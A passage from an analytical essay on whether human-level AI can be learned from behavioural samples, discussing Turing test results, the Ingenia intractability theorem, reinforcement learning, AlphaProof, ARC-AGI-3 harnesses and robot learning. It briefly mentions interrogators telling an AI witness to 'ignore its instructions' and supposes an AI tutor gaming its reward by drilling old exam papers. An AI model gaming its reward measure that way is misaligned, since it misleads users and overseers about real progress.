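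They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models also received a persona, which told them to act like a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Prolific | Students | Overall |
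|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that GPT-4.5 and Llama pass the Turing test when given the persona, because interrogators could not reliably identify the human. The low score for ELIZA shows that the interrogators weren't simply guessing.

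A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human half the time. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time, so its messages must have differed from the human ones in some way they could detect, even if they drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who knew about this result could have reversed each verdict and been right 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than real people did, which is different from behaving as people do.

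The interrogators also made the test fairly easy for the machines. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers might produce different results. They describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence.

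For the narrow claim, the result shows that a language model can pass as a person in a short chat with a layperson. This is weaker evidence that machines can learn human-level cognition from text than it might have seemed a few years earlier, because a persona that writes very short messages and claims to know little hides most human abilities and most of the machine's limitations.

### A prediction and how to refute it

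Van Rooij and colleagues expected results like these. They accept that AI systems can seem impressively human and may even fool people. But they predict that rigorous and unbiased testing will quickly show that these systems differ qualitatively from people, and that their errors "cannot be contained to be small". They write that if you think your AI is very human-like, "you are not testing it critically enough". They expect researchers to keep claiming human-likeness and then debunking it for as long as the field ignores their theorem.

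Binz and colleagues announced Centaur as a model that captures human behaviour, but within months critics had found tests on which it behaves nothing like a person. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) found a similar problem when it tested language models on the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and receive it, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, one who expects the other to ask for 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the requests show how many steps ahead the players think. Nearly all the advanced methods in the study failed to reproduce the spread of answers that people give.

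But nearly everyone, including those who reject the theorem, expects present systems to differ from people in some ways, so finding differences is only weak evidence for the theorem. Many of the differences also have more ordinary explanations. For example, a language model is designed so that it can refer back to any part of its prompt, which would explain how Centaur repeats 64 digits and has nothing to do with the difficulty of searching for a program.

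The remark about critical testing creates another problem, because if passing a test shows that the test was not critical enough, no result can count against the prediction. To avoid this, critics would have to say in advance what a critical test is. Van Rooij and colleagues refer to work by Bowers and others on severe testing, which may provide a starting point, but they don't say what result would change their minds.

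One suitable test would use a system trained only on samples of human behaviour. Critics would choose the tasks, including new ones they had kept secret, and try, with no time limit, to tell the system's records apart from those of people who had not contributed to the training data. Because people differ from each other, the system wouldn't have to match any particular person, but it would have to be no easier to pick out from the group than another person would be. If motivated experts couldn't do better than chance after weeks of trying, the prediction would be false. No system has come close to passing such a test, and the persona in the Turing test would probably be identified within an afternoon.

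Even much weaker results would count against parts of what van Rooij and colleagues say. They write that the systems people produce fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately". In most of the Psych-101 experiments, Centaur captures it better than the models psychologists use, so the claim needs a standard of approximation other than comparison with those models. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that slot-machine tasks are among the simple situations where they accept that learning may work. A single record in Psych-101 can run to around 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so these situations aren't simple in the sense of being short. But the records are repetitive and may contain little relevant information.

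In a more informative experiment, researchers could train a series of models on tasks that require people to take more and more information into account, and record how much data and computing each model needs to reach the same accuracy. If those amounts grew extremely fast well before the tasks became as complicated as ordinary life, that would support the narrow claim for those training methods. If they rose slowly, the theorem would look less relevant to people. Binz and colleagues trained a smaller version of Centaur, which generalised less well to new experiments, but two models are far too few to show how the need for data and computing grows.

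### Unlike people but as good or better

These results measure how closely models resemble people, which is different from whether they have human-level ability. In several of the failures above, the model performed too well. Centaur's ability to repeat 64 digits makes it a poor model of human memory. In the Turing test, interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something were often right.

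Research on reading provides a more careful example. People read a word faster when they can predict it, so a model that predicts words as people do should also predict where they slow down. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that large language models are poor models of human readers because they have become superhuman at prediction. The models have seen more text than any person, and they retain both that text and what they have just read better than people do. Oh and Linzen want researchers to try other designs and training methods, which suggests that they don't regard the mismatch as a permanent barrier.

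Even if van Rooij and colleagues are right that every system will turn out to behave unlike people, this would tell us little about whether a system can match people's abilities. Exceeding people at remembering digits or predicting words doesn't show that a system has human-level abilities overall, because AGI requires roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks.

### Why the best systems are a poor test

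Waiting to see whether the leading systems reach human level across the range is a poor test of the narrow claim, because companies don't train them only on samples of human behaviour. Jones and Bergen note that language models learn from the statistics of text and also from reinforcement learning, where the feedback concerns the system's own attempts and not what a person did.

If a system trained on text and by reinforcement learning reached human level, its success would refute the claim that AGI is impossible but not the narrow claim, whose defenders could say that text was never enough and that reinforcement learning made the difference. This is quite plausible in mathematics. If a computer can check the answers, a system can try thousands of approaches and learn from those that work, including some that no mathematician has written down.

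A model's failure to behave like a person is just as ambiguous. Companies use feedback to make chatbots polite, helpful and well informed, and most people are not reliably any of these. So a chatbot may differ from people because it was trained to. GPT-4.5 did much better in the Turing test when Jones and Bergen told it to act like a bored teenager, which suggests that it had learned more about how people write than its usual style shows.

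The same problem affects one of the comparisons with Centaur. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but that Llama adapted to the change of slot machine more like their simple learning program. The Llama they tested was the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, while Binz and colleagues describe Centaur's starting point only as the pretrained model. Training on human choices may have made Centaur worse at acting like a learner, but Meta's extra training could also explain some or all of the difference.

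A fairer test of the narrow claim would compare the same model when it has only learned to predict human text and after reinforcement learning. It would count against the claim if the first version could already do most of what the second can, given suitable prompts. If nearly all the ability appeared only after reinforcement learning, that would support the claim, at least for text and current methods. Companies have models at both stages, but they mostly publish results for the finished ones. A clean comparison is also getting harder, because a growing share of the text on the internet comes from AI systems that have been through reinforcement learning.

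## How far the narrow claim reaches beyond learning from samples

Early in their paper, van Rooij and colleagues limit their argument to "AI-as-engineering", by which they mean the project of creating AGI through machine learning. After the proof, however, they write that Dr. Ingenia may use "any means or methods for producing the AI", including methods other than machine learning. In the conclusion they claim to have shown that "(re)making human-like or human-level minds is computationally intractable", without mentioning machine learning or samples.

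The theorem covers every method an engineer could use, but only if the engineer has nothing but samples. Without that restriction, the conclusion would look justified even though the paper began with machine learning.

### What Dr. Ingenia may not use

Dr. Ingenia starts with a size limit and a way to draw samples, and the theorem covers every fast procedure that gets from these to a program. She could even read through the samples and write the program by hand. In that sense she can use any method. But an engineer who also has a theory of cognition, a brain scan, or a world to try things out in has a different problem. The proof runs Dr. Ingenia's method on an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and can supply it only with samples, so it can't run a method that also needs a theory of human memory.

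An invented example shows how much such extra information can matter. A clerk receives forms with 1,000 boxes, each ticked or blank at random, and stamps every form "accept" or "reject". She looks only at the same ten boxes on each form and accepts it if an odd number of them are ticked. One time in ten, she uses the wrong stamp by mistake. A learner sees the stamped forms and has to predict the stamp on a new one.

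A few hundred forms contain enough information to identify the right ten boxes, because those ten will almost certainly fit the stamps better than any other group, but they are hard to find. Knowing nine of them doesn't help, because whether the count is odd or even still depends on the tenth, so the learner can't find the boxes one at a time. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need about eight million years to test them all. If the clerk never slipped, Gaussian elimination would find the boxes quickly, as it does for Hirahara's sources, but every wrong stamp adds a false equation. This is a version of a problem called learning parity with noise. Some methods are faster than trying every group, but most computer scientists believe that no method is fast when the number of relevant boxes grows with the length of the form.

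Suppose the learner also has the office manual, which lists the ten boxes under "Dependants" as the only ones the clerk reads but doesn't give her rule. Ten boxes can have 1,024 patterns of ticks, so in seconds a computer could count the stamps for each pattern and predict the more common one. With 20,000 forms, each pattern comes up about 20 times, which is nearly always enough for the correct stamps to outnumber the slips.

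A recording of where the clerk looked would work as well as the manual, and so would permission to submit forms. The learner could submit two forms that differ in a single box and compare the stamps, which will differ 82 percent of the time if the box matters and 18 percent if it doesn't. Fifty pairs for each box, or 100,000 forms in all, are enough to find the ten boxes that matter.

The manual, the camera and the test forms correspond to a theory of cognition, a brain scan and feedback from the world. In all three cases, the clerk's behaviour is the same and is just as hard to learn from random samples alone. The extra information has to be good, though. If the manual lists eleven boxes, including the right ten, the learner only has twice as many patterns to handle. If it lists only nine of the ten, the stamps for every pattern will split about evenly, and the learner will do no better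 than chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues leave some room for theory, since Dr. Ingenia chooses the class of programs she searches. But the class has to be able to express at least simple logic circuits or something similar. This requirement doesn't distinguish between how capable each program is and how varied the class is. The programs that read only the boxes under "Dependants" can't express a circuit that reads any of the other 990 boxes, so the class is too narrow to meet the requirement. Yet one of those programs follows the clerk's rule exactly. A good theory of cognition might likewise pick out a class of very capable programs that share most of their design.

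Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, describes the scope of the result more exactly than the paper's abstract does. According to its report of a talk by van Rooij, learning a model of cognition from example data is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

The brain scan is a less straightforward case than the camera. Hirahara's problem stays hard even for a solver who can inspect the mechanism behind the samples, so van Rooij and colleagues could have given Dr. Ingenia a complete description of her source and still proved their theorem. But the proof would then depend entirely on the limit on her program's size, which leaves no room for all the keys in a vault puzzle. An engineer with a complete description of a brain and enough memory to store it could run it without shortening it, although getting such a description is a separate problem.

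### Building a mind in pieces

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers also can't succeed by building cognition from parts instead of learning the whole at once. If one could tractably model the parts and tractably put them together, the two steps combined would be a tractable way to model the whole, which the theorem rules out. So if the parts are tractable to model, putting them together must be intractable.

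This argument is valid for an engineer who has only samples, as the clerk example shows. The clerk picks out the relevant boxes on a form, then chooses a stamp based on what is in them. Learning to choose the stamp is easy once someone has picked out the boxes. But a learner who has only forms and stamps still has to find the boxes, so dividing the job in two doesn't remove the search.

With the manual, the learner can do both parts quickly, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues get a contradiction only from a procedure that solves AI-by-Learning for every source. The learner's procedure works for this clerk because somebody told the learner how her job divides up. The same procedure would fail on a vault puzzle.

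The argument therefore covers a hybrid system, in which learned components work inside a designed structure, only if engineers must also find that structure from the samples. The structure includes the parts, the information that passes between them, and the way the system combines their results. If engineers can get the structure from another source, the theorem doesn't settle whether learning and combining the parts is tractable.

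Engineers may also have separate training data for the parts. Dr. Ingenia's samples show a situation and what somebody did, but not what the person remembered or planned in between. Examples of what each part should do would give an engineer information that the formal problem doesn't provide. For a similar reason, Guerzhoy thinks learning may become easier when the data include people's written working.

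Van Rooij and colleagues also deny that a single capacity, such as language or perception, would be easier to model than the whole mind. They argue that each of these capacities is already general, because it has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. But an unlimited range doesn't by itself make something hard to learn. The rule for addition, for example, covers infinitely many sums and can still be learned. They would have to show that language and perception lack rules or regularities that a learner could find.

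### Where the structure would come from

The best reply on behalf of van Rooij and colleagues is that nobody has a manual for human cognition, and that writing one may itself be intractable. Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) argue this in *How hard is cognitive science?*. Three of the four authors later worked on the Ingenia theorem.

Their fictional scientist, Dr. Conjectura, has a set of error-free observations, each pairing a situation with what some system did in it. She wants an explanation that fits them all and is short enough to publish. The explanation may be a function, which describes what the system does, or an algorithm, which also describes how it does it. She can restrict the kinds of explanation she considers. For example, she might assume that people assign a value to each option and choose one whose value is above some threshold. She would then look for values and thresholds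 that fit the observed choices.

Rich and colleagues prove the same results for functions and algorithms:

- If explanations can be any length, then for some of the languages she might write them in, no algorithm can always find one that fits or report correctly that there is none.
- If there is a limit on length, an algorithm exists for every language, but for some languages the problem is intractable.
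- With the limit, and provided that the functions or algorithms she considers are themselves tractable, she can quickly check whether a proposed explanation fits.

They add that the problem stays intractable even if an explanation has to fit only half the data. In a dialogue at the end of the paper, Dr. Conjectura objects that she has already narrowed the options by choosing a cognitive architecture. They reply that the remaining space is still "astronomically large" for any architecture with non-trivial computing power.

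But a large space can be easy to search. There are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for stamping a form based on ten known boxes, yet the learner with the manual finds a good one by counting stamps. Finding the ten boxes is much harder, though there are only about 10²³ candidates. The proofs by Rich and colleagues rely on more than the size of the space, and they show that the problem remains intractable even for systems with few internal states and simple rules. However, these are worst-case results, and they don't show that data from human beings are among the hard cases.

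The formal problem also doesn't require the system to be a mind. If the situations are times and places on the coast and the behaviour is the height of the water, Dr. Conjectura is trying to explain the tides. Van Rooij and Guest use the tides to show that prediction is different from explanation, since people had accurate tide tables long before they could explain the tides by the moon's gravity. But people found that explanation even though no fast procedure finds explanations for every set of observations. Human cognition may be far harder to explain than the tides, but showing that would require facts about cognition.

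Besides using records of behaviour, scientists can run experiments, study people with brain injuries and look at brains directly. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) analyse the computational complexity of understanding neural circuits, which is relevant to anyone who hopes to use scans to learn how the brain works. But an engineer who only wanted to copy a circuit wouldn't need to understand it.

Rich and colleagues draw a fairly mild conclusion. When Dr. Conjectura asks whether her work is hopeless, they answer that she could still come across a good explanation by luck and would be able to recognise it. They advise scientists to use many different approaches and not to trust any fixed procedure. Van Rooij and Guest go further. They write that nobody has a tractable account of general capacities such as reasoning and planning, and that none is on its way through machine learning "or otherwise",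 citing Rich and colleagues for "or otherwise". But Rich and colleagues proved only that no fast procedure always finds an explanation, so people might still find one.

The Against Professional Philosophy blog post *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) goes further still, using the result as an argument against mechanism, roughly the view that minds are machines. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty of finding a mechanism is not evidence that there isn't one. Nobody can feasibly work out an RSA private key from the public key, but the private key exists. Rich and colleagues also assume from the start that some algorithm produces the behaviour Dr. Conjectura observes.

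Their paper does make it harder to dismiss the narrow claim by saying that engineers will add the right structure. Someone has to find that structure, and no method is guaranteed to find it. The engineers who designed convolutional networks for images found a useful one, but photographs are a much smaller subject than human cognition. An engineer may need less than a scientist, though, because a structure can make learning easier without correctly describing how people think.

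### Computationalism without makeism

Van Rooij and colleagues accept computationalism, the view that cognition is, or can be understood as, a form of computation. They reject what they call "makeism", the view that it is possible to build cognition in a computer and that building it would be enough to explain it. Some makeists also think that nobody can explain cognition without building it.

One can consistently accept computationalism and reject makeism, because there might be a program that does what a human mind does even if nobody can find it in a reasonable time.

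Van Rooij and colleagues see computation as a tool for testing theories, which doesn't require building a mind. Suppose a psychologist proposes that people form opinions by choosing the most coherent of all possible combinations of 100 beliefs. Unless there is a shortcut, the brain would have to compare about 10³⁰ combinations, so people can't be doing what the theory describes. The psychologist can then look for a version that a brain could carry out.

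They also use sorting to show how little behaviour reveals about the process behind it. There are many methods for sorting a list, and a brain, a computer or even water pipes can carry them out. Someone who sees only the sorted lists can't tell which method produced them. This is a problem for a scientist who wants to know how people think, but it helps an engineer, who can use any method that works.

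Van Rooij and colleagues base their case against the possibility of building cognition on the Ingenia theorem, which they also apply to earlier AI research. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, announced in 1957 that there were already machines that "think, that learn and create". In the 1970s Wendy Lehnert proposed studying language by writing programs based on a model of how people answer questions, and seeing where they failed. Van Rooij and colleagues say their theorem makes it unsurprising that enthusiasm for such projects faded. But these researchers mostly wrote their programs by hand, starting from ideas about how people think, and didn't try to learn them from samples of behaviour, so the theorem doesn't explain why they had trouble. The difficulty of finding a good theory, which Rich and colleagues study, is a better explanation.

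In a later news item from Radboud University, where both work, van Rooij and Guest warn against automating cognitive science. Guest's reasons are practical. Researchers who hand their theoretical work to AI may get stuck in existing theories, and future scientists may never learn to do that work themselves. These would be good reasons for caution even if AI could do the work.

### How the result became "AGI is impossible"

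The claim began to shift from learning to building minds in general before the press covered the paper. In August 2023 Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer who writes about technology, posted a note on the preprint by van Rooij and colleagues. The conclusion he quoted from it, that remaking human-like or human-level minds is intractable, doesn't mention learning from samples.

When the journal published the paper in September 2024, Radboud University issued a press release titled "Don't believe the hype: AGI is far from inevitable". The title states the weakest of the paper's claims, which Guerzhoy accepts, but the text goes further. Computable, a Dutch-language trade magazine, repeated much of it. In its version, van Rooij calls creating AGI with human-level cognition "impossible" and pursuing it a waste of resources. Guest says there will never be enough computing power to do it "using machine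 learning", because natural resources would run out long before then. Of the two researchers, only Guest limits the claim to machine learning. Computable also does so in its opening paragraph, but then quotes van Rooij without that limit.

In the release, van Rooij also argues that human cognition in particular should be hard to reproduce because people in a conversation may draw on something they heard a quarter of an hour ago, a year ago or half a lifetime ago, and any of it might matter. The theorem itself contains no such argument about people. Her point suggests that the situations a learner has to deal with are very long. But length is not decisive if something outside the samples shows the learner which parts matter. If the clerk's form had a million boxes, a learner with the manual would need no more forms than before. It is an open question whether anything could provide similar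 guidance for a lifetime of memories.

ScienceBlog also published Guest's comment, including its limit to machine learning. But a reader who remembered only the word "impossible" from Computable's report could easily mistake the result for the broad claim. The magazine attributes that word to van Rooij, so the overstatement didn't begin with journalists.

Some readers were more careful. In *AI and ML*, a post to an email list for humanities scholars, Thaller (2024) first wrote that the paper claimed it is impossible to base AGI on machine learning. He then corrected himself, quoting the paper's statement that the task is NP-hard and so "possible in principle".

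Others put the two claims together. On 30 September 2024, De Martin shared the press release on an Italian mailing list (*Don't believe the hype*, 2024). Another subscriber replied with a link to Landgrebe and Smith's book, calling it "along the same lines". Both works are sceptical about AGI, but the theorem doesn't support the book's broad claim that AGI is impossible.

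## Learned components, feedback and robot bodies

The Ingenia theorem covers engineers who have only samples of human behaviour. AI companies no longer work under that restriction. They let systems try things and learn from the results, connect language models to software that checks or stores their work, and put models into robots. Each can give a system something that samples of human behaviour leave out.

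### Learning from consequences

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. As with the test forms in the clerk example, the learner uses rewards to find out about cases it chose itself.

The best-known success is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It used the rules and the result of each game. Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) notes that it had no human games to study. It became far better than any person. This shows that a skill people take decades to master can be learned without examples of human behaviour, but it doesn't show that AGI is possible, because playing Go is a tiny part of human cognition.

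Several arguments for the narrow claim no longer apply once a learner gets feedback of this kind. The Ingenia theorem doesn't cover a learner that also gets rewards. Gold's learner fails because it gets no corrections, but a learner that can try things is corrected when an attempt fails. Pearl's argument doesn't apply either, because it is about learners that only observe, and this one intervenes.

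But reinforcement learning has its own search problem. Suppose a lock has 20 digits and opens only when all of them are right. There are 10²⁰ combinations, and a program that tried a billion a second could need about 3,000 years. If the lock clicked whenever a single digit was right, 200 tries would be enough. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can similarly learn behaviour they would almost never have tried before, if the rewards are correct and frequent enough. Without such rewards, a model may never find anything to learn from.

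Companies now use this method on language models that have already learned from text. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem or programming task, and software compares the answers with a known one or tests the code. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and programming because software can check the results, but software cannot check qualities such as the tact of a condolence letter.

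David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning team, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, want to extend reinforcement learning to the rest of life. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI companies are running out of human data good enough to improve their best systems, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies. They write that a system that had learned only from human thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. People got beyond Newton by testing hypotheses against the world.

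Silver and Sutton's main proposal is that rewards should come from observed results rather than experts' guesses about them. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it is guessing how the cake will turn out, and a system that learns from such guesses can't discover recipes the expert fails to appreciate. Someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Similarly, a fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep over many months, and a language tutor from exam results. The user would state a goal, and another network would choose which measurements count towards it.

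This would be much slower than learning Go. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but a fitness assistant has to wait months to see whether its advice worked, and the user may have slept better for another reason, such as less noise from the neighbours. Measurements can also mislead, as when a tutor raises exam results by drilling its pupil on old papers. Silver and Sutton would let users correct the reward when this happens, which brings back some human judgement.

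They also support the narrow claim less than one might expect. They accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human abilities "to a competent level", but doubt that imitation can produce superhuman intelligence. Their argument bears on human-level cognition mainly because people sometimes discover things that nobody has written down, and a system that could never do this would fall short of human level.

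Silver and Sutton admit that the earlier game-playing systems never moved from simulators to open-ended problems. Both have since founded companies to attempt this. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* describes Silver's plan for a system that never stops learning. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, had raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 without an established product, according to Exame. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it was still pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton's company is Oak Lab. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* gives his view that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning after its makers release it. Large investments in serious researchers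 aren't evidence that their approach will lead to AGI.

### How AlphaProof finds a proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is a well-documented example of a hybrid system. It joins a neural network to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

A person using Lean starts with a statement to prove and types commands called tactics, each of which advances the proof by one step. Suppose the statement is "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". One tactic assumes that P and Q are true. Another splits the conclusion into two smaller goals, Q and P, and the assumption proves both. A small, trusted part of Lean then checks the whole proof.

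AlphaProof takes the person's place:

1. Lean prints the current state of the proof as text, with the assumptions so far and the goals that remain.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters reads this text. It suggests several tactics and estimates how many steps the proof still needs.
3. Lean tries each tactic. It rejects the ones that don't work, and the others lead to new states.
4. A search program decides which state to explore next, and the cycle repeats until AlphaProof finds a proof or runs out of time.
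5. Lean checks the finished proof from beginning to end.

The search has to divide its time between tactics that look good and tactics it has hardly tried. Leaving out a small adjustment, it picks the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c·π·√N / (n + 1)

Q is higher when the estimated proof after this tactic is shorter, and π is the probability the network gave the tactic. N is the number of times the search has tried any tactic from this state, n is the number of times it has tried this one, and c sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A tactic with Q = 0.6 and π = 0.5 that the search has tried 80 times scores about 0.66. Another with Q = 0.4 and π = 0.3 that it has tried three times scores 1.15, so the search tries that one next. When a tactic splits a goal into several, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, and the search prioritises the one that looks hardest.

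A language model working alone can write a proof that looks right but contains a mistake. In AlphaProof, a bad suggestion from the network only wastes some time, because Lean won't accept it.

The network first learned from human work. Hubert and colleagues trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. For practice problems, they had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal ones. Many of the translations were wrong, but they were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them. The network then learned from the proofs and disproofs it found. This stage alone took the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's TPU AI chips running for 20 days.

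For the hardest problems, AlphaProof goes on learning after someone gives it the problem. Gemini and some simpler software write hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof practises on these until it can solve the original. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved with different amounts of computing per problem:

| Computing per problem | School competitions (miniF2F) | Past International Mathematical Olympiads | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
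|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days, with practice on variants | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The Olympiad column leaves out geometry. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days, much longer than contestants had. AlphaProof solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, which was also its weakest subject on past Olympiads.

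Newer systems have gone further in mathematics. OpenAI says that one of its language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. AlphaProof is still a useful example because we can see what each part contributes. The theorem's argument against building a mind in pieces doesn't apply to AlphaProof, because nobody had to find Lean by searching through samples of behaviour. Lean also checks every new step the network tries, providing feedback that no collection of human proofs contains.

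### Marcus's case for hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was arguing for systems of this kind long before AlphaProof existed. His 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* describes a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 0110 and 1010, which all end in 0. A person shown 0111 writes 0111, but the network writes 0110 because it has never had to produce a 1 in the last place. The person has understood a rule that holds for any input, "write whatever you see", which a programmer can state in one line.

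The network's answer fits the examples as well as the person's does. The network and the person differ in their inductive bias, and Marcus proposes building a better one into AI systems. In his 2020 paper *The Next Decade in AI*, he calls for systems that combine learning with explicit symbols, a large store of prior knowledge, the ability to reason over it, and internal models of the world that they keep up to date. He has also pointed out that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, since its designers gave it the rules of each game and a method for searching possible moves.

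AlphaProof supports Marcus in one respect, because its learned network and its designed checker do together what neither could do alone. But mathematicians and programmers spent years building that checker, Lean, and its library of theorems, and mathematics is the subject where exact rules work best. Tasks such as running a restaurant have no equivalent checker. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, spent decades writing down common sense as formal rules without producing anything like human-level ability. Marcus gives good reasons to expect gaps in what present networks learn from examples, but it remains open whether more training would fill them, or which designed structure would do so across the whole range of human tasks.

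### One model, two sets of software

The software around a model can make a large difference even if it contains no knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. People can solve all the games.

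A language model can play a game only through a harness, a program that shows it the game, passes on its moves and keeps a record. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September 2026 with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Those two scores come from different settings for how long the model reasons, but the gap was wider with both harnesses on the low setting, at 17.5 percent against 98.0 percent.

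OpenAI had found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders trace the model's low scores to two features of the standard harness. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but the effect was even larger in ARC Prize's own runs with Astra.

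Both changes only let the model keep what it had already worked out, and gave it no information about the games or how people play them. ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison on that harness is between Astra's 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. A better harness and a newer model each raised the score a great deal, so the 7.8 percent did not show what learned systems can't do.

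The way Astra played also complicates Marcus's case. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, with symbols for objects, rules and plans. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver and then added modules for combat and moving guards. Marcus recommends this mixture of learning and explicit symbols, but here the model built the symbolic part itself.

ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

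### World models and robots

Yann LeCun thinks text is too limited a source for human-level intelligence. He has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. A large language model gets roughly the same amount of data from text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

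Counting bytes is a crude way to compare what a child sees with the text used to train a language model. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what it saw just before, and people blind from birth reach human-level cognition without any visual data. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a learner finds structure by predicting one part of its experience from another. Blind people's cognition still suggests that the quantity of visual data isn't what matters most.

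In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposes that machines learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after a given action, and use it to compare plans before acting. He wants the model to predict a summary that omits unpredictable details, such as where each leaf of a tree will be in a second's time.

Meta tested this idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. Its researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The system could then pick up and place objects in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It chose movements by predicting which would bring the scene closest to a photograph of the goal.

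People had steered the arm in those recordings, but the network was learning what happened after each movement, not how to steer as they did. Random movements would have been just as informative. Many other robots learn the steering itself. π0, which Physical Intelligence released in 2024, starts from a model trained on images and text and then learns largely from recordings of people operating robots. Each moment in such a recording is a behavioural sample that pairs what the cameras showed with what the operator did. A robot that learns only from demonstrations therefore falls under the narrow claim in the same way as a chatbot that learns only from text.

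Bender and Koller's argument applies only to training on the form of language, so it doesn't cover a system that is also trained on camera input. The Ingenia theorem still applies to a robot unless the robot also learns from something other than what people did, such as the results of its own actions. Sutton makes a related point with a video of an infant exploring its toys, described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). He focuses on how the infant generates new knowledge by trying things, not on its body.

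Robots have begun to do this too. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence reported on π*0.6, a model that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and the results of its own attempts. It was tested on folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the added experience more than doubled the amount of work it completed and roughly halved its failures. This is real progress, but from a low starting point compared with human manual skill.

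A robot can also learn without demonstrations. In 2019 OpenAI used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The hand was clumsy and completed only a fifth of the hardest scrambles. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, so this system was also a hybrid.

### How much comes from human data

AlphaProof, GPT-6 Astra and π0 all began with models that had learned from what people wrote or did, though AlphaZero and the robot hand did not. A defender of the narrow claim could therefore object that the first three systems learned mostly from human samples, with only minor refinement afterwards.

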